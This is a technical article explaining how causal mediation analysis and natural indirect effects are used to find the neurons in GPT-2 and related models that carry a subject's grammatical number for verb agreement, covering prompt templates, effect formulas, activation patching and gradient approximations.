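# Locating neurons that carry grammatical number in language models with natural indirect effects

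## Number agreement, neurons and the idea of a mediator

Subject-verb agreement is the rule that a verb's form matches the number of its subject, as in "the athlete confuses" and "the athletes confuse". Language models, programs that assign a probability to each possible next piece of a text, mostly follow this rule, but it is harder to establish where inside the model this happens. One approach takes a single value of the thousands a model computes while making a prediction, sets it to what it would have been if the subject had been plural instead of singular, and measures how much the model's preference for the singular verb shifts. The relative size of that shift is the value's natural indirect effect, a measure that comes from medical statistics. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) measured this effect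 for verb agreement in GPT-2, a family of English language models from 2019, and in two other models.

### Why the nearest noun is not enough

In "The key to the cabinets is next to the coins", the verb is singular although the noun just before it is plural. Linguists write the choice as "is/*are", where the asterisk marks the ungrammatical form. "Cabinets" is an attractor, a noun that could lead the model to choose the wrong verb form. A model that copied the number of the most recent noun, which Finlayson and colleagues call a linear analysis, would prefer "are". To prefer "is" for the right reason, a model needs a hierarchical analysis, which treats "the key to the cabinets" as a single phrase headed by "key".

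Copying the first noun's number instead would work here but fail in other sentences. After "The friend that the lawyers", the next verb is "like", because its subject is the plural "lawyers". After "The farmer that the parents love", the next verb is "confuses", because its subject is the singular "farmer". No fixed position in the sentence always supplies the right number.

Researchers usually test models on such sentences by checking whether the correct verb form gets the higher probability, and language models do well at this even in difficult contexts. But a good score doesn't show how the model chooses the verb. It could pass the cabinets test with a shallow trick, such as skipping any noun that follows a preposition. Finding the mechanism requires looking inside the model, and *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) divides attempts to do this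 into two broad kinds. Probing examines how far a model's internal vectors encode syntactic information. Causal analysis, which includes measuring natural indirect effects, looks for the mechanisms that influence the model's behaviour.

### How a transformer gets to a verb

GPT-2 is a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in an embedding table. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. The model has a separate vector for every token position at every layer, so if each word of "The key to the cabinets" is one token, there are five vectors at the embedding stage and five more after each layer.

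In the main agreement studies, a neuron is one coordinate of a layer's hidden vector at one token position. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and 768 coordinates per vector, which makes 9,216 neurons at each position, excluding the embeddings. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and 1,600 coordinates per vector, which makes 76,800. Other studies use "neuron" for the units inside a layer's feed-forward block, which are different objects.

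Each layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block has several attention heads that work in parallel. For a given position, each head computes non-negative weights that sum to one over the positions available to it, then uses them to average information from those positions. The feed-forward block computes an update for each position from the vector at that position alone. Both blocks add their output to the existing vector, so a value can persist at the same coordinate through several layers.

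Attention is thus the only way information moves between positions. GPT-2 predicts the verb from the vector at the last token of the prompt, here "cabinets". The model can favour "is" because of "key" only if attention has carried the noun's singular number to that position in some layer, either directly or through the words in between.

At the top of the stack, the model converts the last position's vector into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

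p(w) = exp(z_w) / Σ_v exp(z_v)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is the same for every token, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another:

p(are) / p(is) = exp(z_are − z_is)

The ratio of two verb probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, and it grows exponentially with that difference. Raising the difference by 1 multiplies the ratio by about 2.7, and raising it by 5 multiplies it by about 148. Measures built on this ratio can therefore run into the thousands even when the logits change only moderately.

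In GPT-2, each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the vector at "key" is the same whatever words follow. A masked model such as BERT attends in both directions and is trained to fill in hidden tokens in the middle of a text. When the verb of the cabinets sentence is masked, BERT's vector at "key" can contain information about "coins". A curve of effects across layers can therefore mean different things in the two kinds of model.

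### Total, direct and indirect effects

A mediator is an intermediate variable through which a cause affects an outcome. Judea Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, used the example of a drug that gives some patients a headache. Patients with a headache tend to take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The aspirin is the mediator, and the problem is to work out how much of the drug's benefit comes through the aspirin and how much would be there without it.

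Write Y(d, a) for a patient's recovery, with d = 1 if the patient gets the drug and d = 0 if not, and a for the amount of aspirin. Write A(1) for the aspirin this patient would take on the drug, and A(0) for the amount without it. Pearl also describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. Suppose in addition that aspirin alone does nothing for the disease. With recovery counted as 1 and no recovery as 0, the effects come out like this:

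| Effect | Comparison | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Y(1, A(1)) − Y(0, A(0)) | 1 |
| Controlled direct, aspirin fixed at a full dose | Y(1, dose) − Y(0, dose) | 1 |
| Controlled direct, aspirin fixed at none | Y(1, none) − Y(0, none) | 0 |
| Natural direct | Y(1, A(0)) − Y(0, A(0)) | 0 |
| Natural indirect | Y(0, A(1)) − Y(0, A(0)) | 0 |

The total effect compares taking the drug, along with any aspirin it leads the patient to take, with not taking the drug. A controlled direct effect makes the same comparison with aspirin fixed at an amount the experimenter chooses, and it changes with that amount. The natural direct effect instead keeps aspirin at the amount this patient would have taken without the drug. The natural indirect effect measures what happens when the patient doesn't take the drug but takes the amount of aspirin they would have taken with it.

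"Natural" means that the mediator takes a value it would have had under one of the two conditions, not one the experimenter picked. Indirect effects have to be defined this way because, as Pearl points out, holding a variable constant can block the path through the mediator but not the direct path. In a network, picking a constant corresponds to setting a neuron to zero, a common form of ablation. Zero may be far from any value the neuron takes on ordinary text, so the output may change for reasons unrelated to number.

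The two natural effects in the table add up to 0, while the total effect is 1. In a linear system, the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total. But this patient's drug and aspirin work only in combination, and each natural effect measures the result of changing only one of them. Transformers are also nonlinear, so a neuron that matters only when other neurons change with it can have a natural indirect effect of zero when changed alone.

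The definitions go back to Robins and Greenland (1992), who used the term "pure" direct effect in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*. Pearl kept the definition but changed "pure" to "natural". According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), a survey of Robins's work, Robins and Greenland paired the direct effect with an indirect effect that leaves the drug on while aspirin changes, Y(1, A(1)) − Y(1, A(0)). For the patient above, this indirect effect is 1, which attributes the whole benefit to the path through aspirin, while Pearl's indirect effect is 0. The agreement studies follow Pearl by keeping the original prompt and changing only the mediator.

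### What people do not allow and networks do

In patients, Y(0, A(1)) is almost impossible to observe. A doctor can only learn how much aspirin a patient takes on the drug by giving them the drug, and then the patient is no longer untreated. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomized crossover trial, in which each participant goes through both conditions, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Randomizing an intervention that blocks the mediator's effect does not separate the two effects either if exposure and mediator interact.

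Researchers who want to estimate natural effects from human data therefore have to make assumptions, and a scoping review, *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research*, lists four. Three rule out unmeasured common causes of exposure and outcome, of mediator and outcome, and of exposure and mediator. The fourth, usually the hardest to defend, is that the exposure does not change anything else that affects both mediator and outcome. This condition would fail if the drug raised blood pressure, and high blood pressure both caused headaches and slowed recovery. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* notes that the independence required by Pearl's identification formula cannot be tested even in principle, because it relates what would happen to a person under one treatment to what would happen to the same person under another, and no experiment shows both.

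A trained language model can process "The key to the cabinets" and then "The keys to the cabinets" without the first run affecting the second. The experimenter can record any neuron's value under the plural prompt and write it into a fresh run of the singular one. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) consider this a major advantage over studies of patients, because the experimenter can observe the model's output for the same sentence under any intervention.

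A NeurIPS reviewer (2020) of the shorter conference version of that work complained that it stated no assumptions about confounding, and suggested that residual connections, which add each block's output to the existing vector, might violate them. Taken literally, the fourth condition does fail throughout a transformer, because changing the subject changes the early layers, which feed both the neuron under study and, by other routes, the output. But the conditions are for inferring an unobserved counterfactual from observed data. Here the experimenter can compute the counterfactual directly, by keeping the early layers at their values under the original prompt, overwriting one neuron and running the rest of the network. Only the average over sentences still has to be estimated, and it depends on the sentences chosen.

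Even an exactly computed effect can be hard to interpret, because setting one neuron to its plural value while all its neighbours keep their singular values may put the network in a state that no real sentence produces.

### From gender bias to grammar

The first large application to language models was *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020). It gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. The response variable was the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun divided by that of the stereotypical one. In one example, "he" gets about 3% and "she" about 22% after "the nurse", a ratio of 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the relative change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

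The neuron experiments combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts, and used the neurons at the position of the profession word as mediators. Separate experiments used attention heads as mediators, on sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people. In a control using a copy of GPT-2 Small with random weights, the total effect on the professions prompts was 0.12, compared with 112 for the trained model, so the effect evidently came from training.

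The main finding was that the effect is concentrated in a small part of the network. In GPT-2 Small, changing about 4% of the neurons together had as much effect as changing all of them, and 10 of the 144 attention heads matched the full set. Neuron effects were strongest in the embeddings and the first layer, with a smaller rise in the middle layers, where the strongest heads were. In the longer version, none of the five other models tested showed GPT-2's peak at the embeddings followed by a rapid drop. Three of the five were masked models, for which the team had to try several ways of scoring continuations longer than one token.

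Another NeurIPS reviewer objected that prompts like these test bias mainly at the level of single words. The objection has some merit, because only the profession varies within a template, and a model can favour "she" after "nurse" by associating the two words, without using the sentence's structure.

Number agreement is in some ways a cleaner test than gender bias. Ideally a model would give "he" and "she" equal probability after "The nurse said that", so a ratio far from 1 is a fault, and the neurons with large effects are carrying something unwanted. After "The key to the cabinets", the ratio between the singular and plural verb forms should be far from 1, because only the singular is grammatical and training to predict real text rewards a strong preference for it. The intervention also changes less of the meaning. Replacing "nurse" with "man" removes a profession as well as changing the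 gender, whereas replacing "author" with "authors" changes only the number. And because the right verb depends on how the words group together, an experimenter can keep the same nouns and verbs, vary the structure around them, and see whether the same neurons still matter.

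## Building the prompts and measuring the model's preference

To measure what a neuron does for agreement, an experimenter needs prompts that stop just before a verb, and a number for how strongly the model favours one form of that verb. Finlayson and colleagues built their prompts from six sentence structures:

| Structure | Example prompt | Right verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | The athlete | confuses |
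| Within object relative clause | The friend (that) the lawyers | like |
| Across one distractor | The kids gently | admire |
| Across two distractors | The father openly and deliberately | avoids |
| Across prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars | approves |
| Across object relative clause | The farmer (that) the parents love | confuses |

An object relative clause describes a noun that is the object of the clause's own verb. In the second row, the lawyers like the friend, so "friend" is an attractor that comes before the subject. In the last two rows, the attractor comes between the subject and the verb. The distractors are adverbs, which carry no number. "Openly and deliberately" and "behind the cars" both put three words between the subject and the verb, so comparing them separates the effect of an attractor from the effect of distance.

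### Templates and the swap

Each structure has a template with slots that a program fills from word lists. The original templates and vocabulary came from Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, a study of an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. Their lists had 20 nouns for subjects and objects and 15 verbs, chosen so that no combination would be semantically odd. They left out relative clauses because a clause such as "that the parents love" contains a second subject-verb agreement. Finlayson and colleagues added templates for these clauses, enlarged the vocabulary, and drew 300 prompts at random for each structure from all possible combinations of nouns and verbs.

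The prompts combine nouns and verbs at random instead of using sentences from a corpus. Words that often occur together in real text also occur together in the training data, so a model trained on thousands of examples of "the author writes" can predict "writes" without identifying which noun is the subject. Random pairing makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it entirely, since some of the random pairs will also be common. Later work added control prompts made of frequent word pairs.

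Templates also let the experimenter study one kind of sentence at a time. Lakretz and colleagues found a unit in their network that stored singular number. When they set it to zero, accuracy on template sentences with a singular subject and a plural attractor fell from 87.2% to 54.2%, close to guessing. The same change lowered accuracy by less than 10 percentage points on corpus sentences that mixed many constructions, so anyone who had used only the corpus sentences could easily have missed the unit.

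A few hundred prompts with a small vocabulary are a narrow sample, so the results may not carry over to other words, let alone other constructions. Chang and Bergen (2023) review more than 250 studies in *Language Model Behavior* and report that performance on long-range agreement varies with the particular nouns, verbs and intervening words.

Finlayson and colleagues change each prompt with an operation called swap-number, which replaces the subject with the same noun in the other number and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, "The mother behind the cars" becomes "The mothers behind the cars". In "The friend that the lawyers", "lawyers" becomes "lawyer" and "friend" stays the same. The attractor never changes, so in each pair of prompts that has one, the subject and attractor match in number in exactly one prompt.

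*Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT‑2* (2025) instead changes number by varying how many subjects there are, so that "Alice" takes "walks" and "Alice and Bob" takes "walk". This adds two words and moves everything after them to a later position. Swap-number keeps the two prompts the same length, provided the noun is a single token in both forms.

### Why subject and verb must be single tokens

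Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, state this requirement for both the subject and the verb. The subject has to meet it because the method copies a neuron's value from the plural run into the same position in the singular run. If the tokenizer kept a singular noun whole but split its plural in two, the subject's position in one run would have no exact counterpart in the other.

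The verb forms need to be single tokens because probabilities of sequences with different lengths are hard to compare. In a model like GPT-2, the probability of a two-token verb is the product of two probabilities, so the form with fewer tokens tends to score higher. If "confuses" were two tokens and "confuse" one, part of the apparent preference for "confuse" would come from the tokenizer. Vig and colleagues also kept only professions that GPT-2 does not split, but some of their other experiments needed longer continuations, so they used the geometric mean of the token probabilities there. This reduces the penalty for length but also changes what the number measures.

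The rule limits the prompts to very frequent nouns and verbs, because tokenizers keep common words whole and split rarer ones. When Mueller and colleagues translated the prompts into other languages, they often had few usable sentences left, so they made a second set with shorter words, such as "cats" and "see" in place of "managers" and "observe". The results agreed across the two sets. They had to drop one multilingual model, XLM-R, because its tokenizer split too many of their words, and they could study only languages with plenty of training text. The method therefore cannot show how a model handles agreement when the noun or verb is split into several tokens, in which case the plural ending may be a separate token.

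### From two probabilities to a total effect

Take a prompt u with a singular subject and a verb v. Finlayson and colleagues measure the model's preference as the probability of the wrong form divided by that of the right form:

y(u_sg, v) = p(v_pl | u_sg) / p(v_sg | u_sg)

A value below 1 means that the model prefers the right verb. Like any ratio of two softmax probabilities, y depends only on the difference between the logits, here z_pl for the plural verb form and z_sg for the singular one:

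y = exp(z_pl − z_sg)

The total probability of all the other words therefore doesn't affect y. A model that gives the two forms 0.2% and 4% has the same y as one that gives them 0.002% and 0.04%, although the second model gives this verb almost no probability.

After the swap, the numerator and denominator keep the same verb forms, but the plural form is now the right one:

y_swap = p(v_pl | u_pl) / p(v_sg | u_pl)

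A model that follows the rule should now give a value above 1. The total effect (TE) is the relative change from the original value, y_null:

TE = (y_swap − y_null) / y_null = y_swap / y_null − 1

The same quantity has a more symmetrical form. If the experimenter had started from the plural prompt, the wrong verb would have been the singular one, so y(u_pl, v) = p(v_sg | u_pl) / p(v_pl | u_pl). This is y_swap upside down. Substituting 1/y(u_pl, v) for y_swap gives

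TE = 1 / [y(u_sg, v) · y(u_pl, v)] − 1

Exchanging singular and plural leaves this formula unchanged, so it doesn't matter which of the two prompts counts as the original.

Here is an example with invented probabilities:

| Prompt | p(confuse) | p(confuses) | confuse ÷ confuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The athlete | 0.002 | 0.040 | 0.05 |
| The athletes | 0.030 | 0.001 | 30 |

The ratio rises from 0.05 to 30, so TE = 30/0.05 − 1 = 599. The symmetrical formula also gives 599, since y for the plural prompt is 1/30 and TE = 1/(0.05 × 1/30) − 1. The swap moves the logit difference between "confuse" and "confuses" from about −3.0 to about 3.4, a change of 6.4, and exp(6.4) is about 600.

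Those two logit differences aren't the same distance from zero because this invented model has a slight bias towards "confuse" whatever the subject is. If b is this bias and a is half the shift between the two prompts, the logit difference is b − a for the singular prompt and b + a for the plural one. Here a is 3.2 and b is 0.2. Subtracting one difference from the other removes b, which leaves TE = exp(2a) − 1. The total effect therefore depends only on how far the subject's number shifts the model's preference, and not on a general bias towards one verb form.

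To see the model's preference on a single prompt, Finlayson and colleagues use a second measure, the grammaticality margin G = 1/y. It is 20 for "The athlete" and 30 for "The athletes". The total effect for a pair of prompts is the product of their margins minus 1.

### Margin and accuracy

Agreement studies usually report accuracy, which records only whether the right verb form is the likelier one, so y = 0.05 and y = 0.95 count the same. A margin distinguishes a model that is nearly indifferent from one that strongly favours the right form. It can also keep changing after accuracy reaches 100%, as accuracy already had on simple agreement for the network of Lakretz and colleagues.

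A model can have a large total effect and still prefer the wrong verb. Suppose a model favours the plural so strongly that y is 2 for the singular prompt, which is an error, and 0.01 for the plural prompt. TE is then 1/(2 × 0.01) − 1 = 49, although the model gets one of the two prompts wrong. A model that always favours the plural form by 20 to 1 has y values of 20 and 1/20. Its accuracy is also 50%, but its TE is 0 because the subject's number does not change its preference.

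### What GPT-2 prefers

When the subject and verb were adjacent, Finlayson and colleagues found total effects between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the size of GPT-2. Vig and colleagues found total effects below 250 for gender bias in all cases. Larger effects for agreement are unsurprising, because training rewards correct agreement. In copies of the models with random weights, the total effects were close to zero for every structure.

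They had expected larger models to show larger effects, because larger models choose the right verb more often. Chang and Bergen also conclude that predictions generally become more grammatical with model size. But the total effects did not grow steadily with size. With adverbs between subject and verb, the two smallest models, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2 Small, had the highest values. With attractors in between, GPT-2 Medium tended to have the highest. These findings are compatible with better accuracy in larger models, since a larger model can get more sentences right while favouring the right verb less strongly in the sentences that a small model already got right.

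Adverbs raised the total effect, even though extra distance might be expected to make agreement harder. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that an adverb signals an upcoming verb, which makes both verb forms more likely but helps the correct one more. In their follow-up analysis, the probabilities of both forms did rise, by visibly similar amounts on a logarithmic scale. This supports their explanation less than it seems to, because equal rises on a logarithmic scale multiply both probabilities by the same factor and leave y unchanged. For the total effect to rise, the correct form must gain by a larger factor, at least in some prompts. The difference could be too small to see on such a plot, since a difference of 0.7 in the logarithm is enough to double a ratio. In GPT-2 Medium, adverbs had little effect on the grammaticality margin.

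Prepositional phrases and relative clauses between subject and verb lowered both the total effect and the margin. Distance alone can't be the cause, since the two-adverb prompts separate subject and verb by the same distance as the prepositional-phrase prompts. Whether the attractor was singular or plural made little difference to the total effect across prepositional phrases, but across relative clauses the effect was larger with a singular attractor. Leaving out "that" reduced the total effect only slightly across relative clauses. Within relative clauses, the result depended on the model. GPT-2 Medium favoured the right verb more strongly without "that", and Finlayson and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

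The margins reported for GPT-2 Medium were higher for plural subjects than for singular ones in every structure, whatever the number of the attractor. An attractor that matched the subject in number gave a higher margin than one that didn't, but the difference was never large enough to reverse this order. A plural noun before the subject, as in "The friends that the lawyer", had the largest effect. It greatly reduced the margin for singular subjects and greatly increased it for plural ones, to above the level of simple agreement.

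Finlayson and colleagues think GPT-2 may treat the plural verb as a default. English gives some reason for this, because "confuses" is used only with the third person singular, while "confuse" is also the infinitive and the form used with "I", "you" and "we". Lakretz and colleagues point out that the plural form is therefore almost always more frequent, so predicting it is a good strategy when a network hasn't clearly identified the subject. Their network was right in 92.0% of sentences with a plural subject and a singular noun in between, and in 87.2% of those with a singular subject and a plural noun in between.

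Among the other models tested, XLNet had total effects similar to GPT-2's except in sentences with relative clauses. Transformer-XL, which uses longer contexts, had much smaller effects. The suggested reason is that Transformer-XL spreads its probability over more words. That alone can't explain the smaller effects, because probability that goes to other words cancels out of y, so the two verb forms must also be closer in probability in that model.

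### How a few prompts can decide the average

These total effects are means over prompts, and a mean of ratios can be misleading. Suppose the swap leaves y unchanged in nine of ten prompts, a ratio of 1, and multiplies it by 100 in the tenth. The mean ratio is 10.9, so the mean effect is 9.9. A model in which the swap multiplied y by 10.9 in every prompt would have the same mean effect, although the first model responds to the subject's number in only one prompt of ten.

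Vig and colleagues chose a relative change because y varies so much between prompts. When they put "woman" in the subject slot of their 17 templates, "she" was between 2.5 and 45.1 times as likely as "he". Dividing by the starting value removes differences in level but gives great weight to prompts where that value is tiny. In subject-verb agreement, those are the prompts where the model is already most confident. If "confuse" after "The athlete" had a probability of 0.0002 instead of 0.002, y would start at 0.005, and the total effect would be 5,999 instead of 599. The average in the gender study also combined very different effects, since GPT-2 Small's total effect was 129 for stereotypically female professions and 15 for stereotypically male ones.

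The alternative is to average the change in the logit difference, which is the logarithm of y_swap/y_null. The two models with a mean effect of 9.9 then get different averages, 0.46 for the one that responds in a single prompt and 2.39 for the one that responds in all ten. Logarithms also treat increases and decreases symmetrically. If the swap multiplies y by 100 in one prompt and divides it by 100 in another, the logit shifts are 4.6 and −4.6, which average to zero. The relative changes are 99 and −0.99, which average to 49, because y can't fall by more than 100% but can rise without limit. Prompts in which the swap pushes the model the wrong way can therefore contribute very little to the mean relative change.

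The published differences also look smaller on the logit scale. Total effects of 1,000 and 5,000 correspond to shifts of 6.9 and 8.5 if all prompts behave alike, and the gender-bias ceiling of 250 corresponds to 5.5. If the prompts differ, the true average shifts are lower, by an amount that can't be calculated from the mean of the ratios alone. The order of two models with total effects of 1,000 and 5,000 could even reverse. A few very confident prompts in some models may therefore partly explain the irregular relation between total effect and model size.

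Vig and colleagues repeated their analysis with three other measures, one based on the logarithm of a probability ratio, and found broadly the same patterns. But the total effects they list under all four measures come from their pronoun sentences, where the average effect is about 1 or less, so those figures are weak evidence about averages in the thousands.

The average logit difference also doesn't show how often the model prefers the right verb. Raising the odds in favour of that verb from 20:1 to 40:1 increases the logit difference by 0.7, as does raising them from 1:2 to 1:1, but only the second change brings the model to the edge of choosing correctly. An average shift therefore needs an accuracy figure beside it.

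## Computing the indirect effect of one neuron

The total effect compares two whole prompts. The natural indirect effect (NIE) measures how far one neuron can move the model's preference on its own. Finlayson and colleagues define it for a neuron z as

NIE(z) = mean over u, v of [ y(u, v; z = z_swap) / y(u, v) − 1 ]

As before, y(u, v) is the probability of the wrong verb form divided by that of the right one. In the numerator of the indirect effect, the model reads the same prompt u, but z is set to the value it takes when the model reads the swapped prompt.

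### The procedure

For one prompt and one neuron, the computation has four steps:

1. Run the swapped prompt, for example "The athletes", and store the neuron's value.
2. Run the original prompt, "The athlete", and record y.
3. Run the original prompt again, but overwrite the neuron with its stored value and let the later layers continue from there.
4. Compute y from the new verb probabilities, divide it by the original y and subtract 1.

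The experimenter repeats this for every neuron and every prompt, then averages each neuron's results over the prompts. Steps 1 and 2 are needed only once per prompt, because one run gives the values of all the neurons. The method is a form of activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of a model into another.

Only neurons in the same layer as the changed neuron or in earlier layers keep their original values, although Mueller and colleagues write that all the other neurons do. Neurons in later layers have to recompute theirs, because otherwise the change could reach the output only through the residual connections.

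In the invented example, the model assigns "confuse" a probability of 0.002 and "confuses" 0.040 after "The athlete", so y is 0.05. Suppose that overwriting one neuron with its value from "The athletes" raises "confuse" to 0.0024 and leaves "confuses" at 0.040. Then y is 0.06, and the neuron's NIE for this prompt is 0.06/0.05 − 1 = 0.2. That is about 0.03% of the full swap's total effect of 599. On the logit scale, the neuron's share is nearly 3%, because it changes the logit difference by 0.18 and the full swap changes it by 6.4.

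Most of the code needed for these interventions is now available in libraries. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) describe one, *pyvene*, that attaches small functions to a model's components. These functions save or overwrite values as the model computes them. Stanford NLP's *Introduction to pyvene* calls the example under intervention the "base" and the example that supplies the new values the "source". In one demonstration, GPT-2 runs on the base "The capital of Spain is" with three coordinates in its first layer set to their values from the source "The capital of Italy is".

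A comment in the demonstration's code wrongly describes position 3 as the third token. The library counts from zero, so position 3 is the fourth token, "Spain". Making the replacement at the third token, "of", would have no effect, because GPT-2's vectors there don't depend on the country that follows.

An experimenter can catch such mistakes by testing cases with known answers. Overwriting a neuron with its own original value must give an effect of 0, and so must any replacement at a position before the subject in GPT-2. Replacing the subject's whole embedding must reproduce the total effect, because the subject is the only word that differs between the prompts.

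### What the sign and size mean

For a single prompt, the NIE depends only on how far the replacement shifts the logit difference between the wrong and right verb forms. If the shift is δ, then

NIE = exp(δ) − 1

Like the total effect, the NIE can't fall below −1 but has no upper limit, so equal shifts in opposite directions give NIEs of different sizes. Shifts of 0.18 and −0.18 give 0.2 and −0.17, while shifts of 3 and −3 give 19.1 and −0.95.

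A positive NIE means that the neuron's value from the plural prompt moves the model towards the plural verb, as a plural subject should. A negative NIE means that this value moves the model towards the singular verb. Mueller and colleagues describe neurons with a positive NIE as encoding a preference for correct verb forms, and those with a negative NIE as encoding a preference for incorrect ones. A neuron with a negative NIE isn't necessarily a fault in the model, since it could partly offset other neurons that push too hard towards the plural verb.

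A neuron's NIE can be near zero for several reasons. The neuron may contribute little to agreement, which is how Mueller and colleagues interpret a near-zero effect. Its value may also hardly differ between the two prompts, even though it strongly influences the choice of verb. A neuron that always favours "confuses", whatever the subject, would have an NIE of zero. So would a neuron that raises the probabilities of "confuse" and "confuses" by the same factor, perhaps because it helps the model predict that a verb comes next. Finally, a neuron may have an effect only when others change with it, as with the patient who needed both drug and aspirin.

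Averaging relative changes over prompts gives increases more weight than decreases here too. A replacement that multiplies y by 1.5 in half the prompts and divides it by 1.5 in the other half has a mean NIE of 0.08, even though the logit shifts average to zero. Neurons with inconsistent effects can therefore get positive scores, and a researcher who selects the highest-scoring neurons for further study may include them. Reporting the mean logit shift beside the NIE would show which neurons consistently shift y in one direction.

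### Which values count as neurons

Mueller and colleagues list 9,984 neurons for BERT and 25,600 for GPT-2 Medium. BERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 coordinates, and GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. The totals equal 13 × 768 and 25 × 1,024, so they count the coordinates of one vector for each layer plus one for the embeddings.

These counts also cover only one token position. A five-token prompt has 128,000 such values in GPT-2 Medium. The experimenter's choice of position strongly affects how to interpret the results.

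Layers are numbered differently for neurons and attention heads. For neurons, Vig and colleagues call the embeddings layer 0, and Finlayson and colleagues list layers 0 to 6 for the six-layer DistilGPT-2, which fits the same convention. But their attention heads in the 12-layer GPT-2 Small include head 11-11, so head numbering starts with 0 at the first transformer layer. Head 0-10 is therefore one layer above the neurons of layer 0.

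The totals rule out the units inside the feed-forward block, because GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 of those per layer. They don't determine exactly which values the experimenter overwrites, because the attention block, the feed-forward block and the layer as a whole each output 1,024 coordinates. Vig and colleagues define a neuron as a coordinate of a word's representation in a layer, which suggests that the experimenter overwrites the output of the whole layer.

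The effect of overwriting a coordinate can depend heavily on whether it is in the layer's output or the feed-forward block's output. Suppose a coordinate enters a layer with the value 3.0 in the singular run and 5.0 in the plural run, and in both runs the attention block adds 0.5 and the feed-forward block adds 0.2. The layer's outputs are then 3.7 and 5.7, so overwriting one with the other may have a large effect. The feed-forward block's own output is 0.2 in both runs, so overwriting it has no effect. The library of Wu and colleagues lets the user choose which of these outputs to overwrite. Anyone who reuses the code that Finlayson and colleagues released should check which module's output it changes before comparing results with those of another study.

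### The cost of one run per neuron

For each prompt, GPT-2 Medium needs 25,600 runs that each replace one neuron, plus one run of the original prompt and one of the swapped prompt. Finlayson and colleagues used 300 prompts per structure, so each structure needs about 7.7 million runs. All six structures need about 46 million, before counting variants such as singular and plural attractors. GPT-2 XL has 78,400 neurons, counted the same way, so it needs about three times as many runs, and each takes longer.

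Batching makes this manageable. The experimenter feeds the model many copies of the same prompt at once and overwrites a different neuron in each copy. With 512 copies per batch, testing 25,600 neurons takes 50 batches per prompt, or 15,000 batches for 300 prompts. The arithmetic stays the same, but a graphics processor handles one batch of 512 far more efficiently than 512 separate runs.

The experimenter can also start the computation from the overwritten layer, since everything below it is the same as in the original run. The number of layers left to compute ranges from 24, for a replacement in the embeddings, to zero, for a replacement in the last layer's output. Every level has the same number of neurons, so the average is 12 layers, which halves the work. In GPT-2, the vectors at positions before the overwritten one don't change either, so the experimenter can reuse them.

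The computation required still limits what researchers can study. In *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022) changed each neuron at all token positions at once, partly to save computation, but they still lacked the computing resources to include their largest model in the neuron analysis.

### Estimating all the effects from one gradient

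A cheaper method, known as attribution patching, estimates the effects from a gradient. The gradient of log y gives, for every neuron, the rate at which the logit difference changes when the neuron's value changes slightly. Multiplying that rate by the actual difference between the neuron's two values gives an estimate of the shift:

δ ≈ (z_swap − z_original) × ∂ log y / ∂z

One backward pass gives the rates for all 25,600 neurons. Each prompt therefore requires only two forward passes and one backward pass, and 300 prompts require 900 passes instead of 7.7 million.

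If the experimenter takes the gradient of y and divides by y to get a relative change, the estimate of the NIE is δ instead of exp(δ) − 1. The two are close for small shifts, such as 0.18 and 0.2 for a shift of 0.18. But for a shift of 3, the estimate would be 3 when the true effect is 19.1, and for a shift of −3, it would be −3, although the NIE can't be below −1. Estimating the logit shift and then converting it avoids this error.

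Other errors remain, because the gradient describes only very small changes around the original run. For example, if an attention head divides its attention between two words and one word's score is 5 higher than the other's, that word gets 99.3% of the attention, and a small change in the scores has almost no effect. If the replacement reduces the difference in scores from 5 to 1, the word's share falls to 73.1%, a drop of 26 percentage points. The gradient predicts a drop of less than 3 points. It can therefore badly underestimate the effect of a neuron that acts by redirecting attention.

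A neuron can also affect the output along several paths that nearly cancel. If one path shifts the logit difference by 2.0 and another by −1.9, the total shift is 0.1. A 10% error in the estimate for one path is larger than this total and can give the estimated total the wrong sign.

Replacing a single coordinate is usually a smaller change than replacing a whole vector, so the approximation should work better for neurons than for entire layers. A sensible compromise is to rank the neurons by their estimated effects and compute the exact effects of those near the top. This misses any neuron that the gradient wrongly ranks low, so the experimenter should also check a random sample of the rest. Finlayson et al. and Mueller et al. measured the effects by replacing the neurons' activations, so approximation errors don't affect their results.

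### Why the effects do not add up

The NIEs of individual neurons don't sum to the total effect, so an NIE can't be read as a neuron's share of it. Suppose that 35 neurons like the one in the example each multiply y by 1.2, and that their logit shifts add. Changing all of them together multiplies y by 1.2 to the power of 35, or about 590, which is nearly the swap's full effect of multiplying y by 600. But their NIEs sum to only 35 × 0.2 = 7.

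Vig and colleagues found a gap of this kind for gender bias. They compared the sum of the single-neuron effects with the effect of changing all the neurons together, which by definition equals the total effect. The last column below converts the joint effect into a logit shift, as if every prompt behaved alike:

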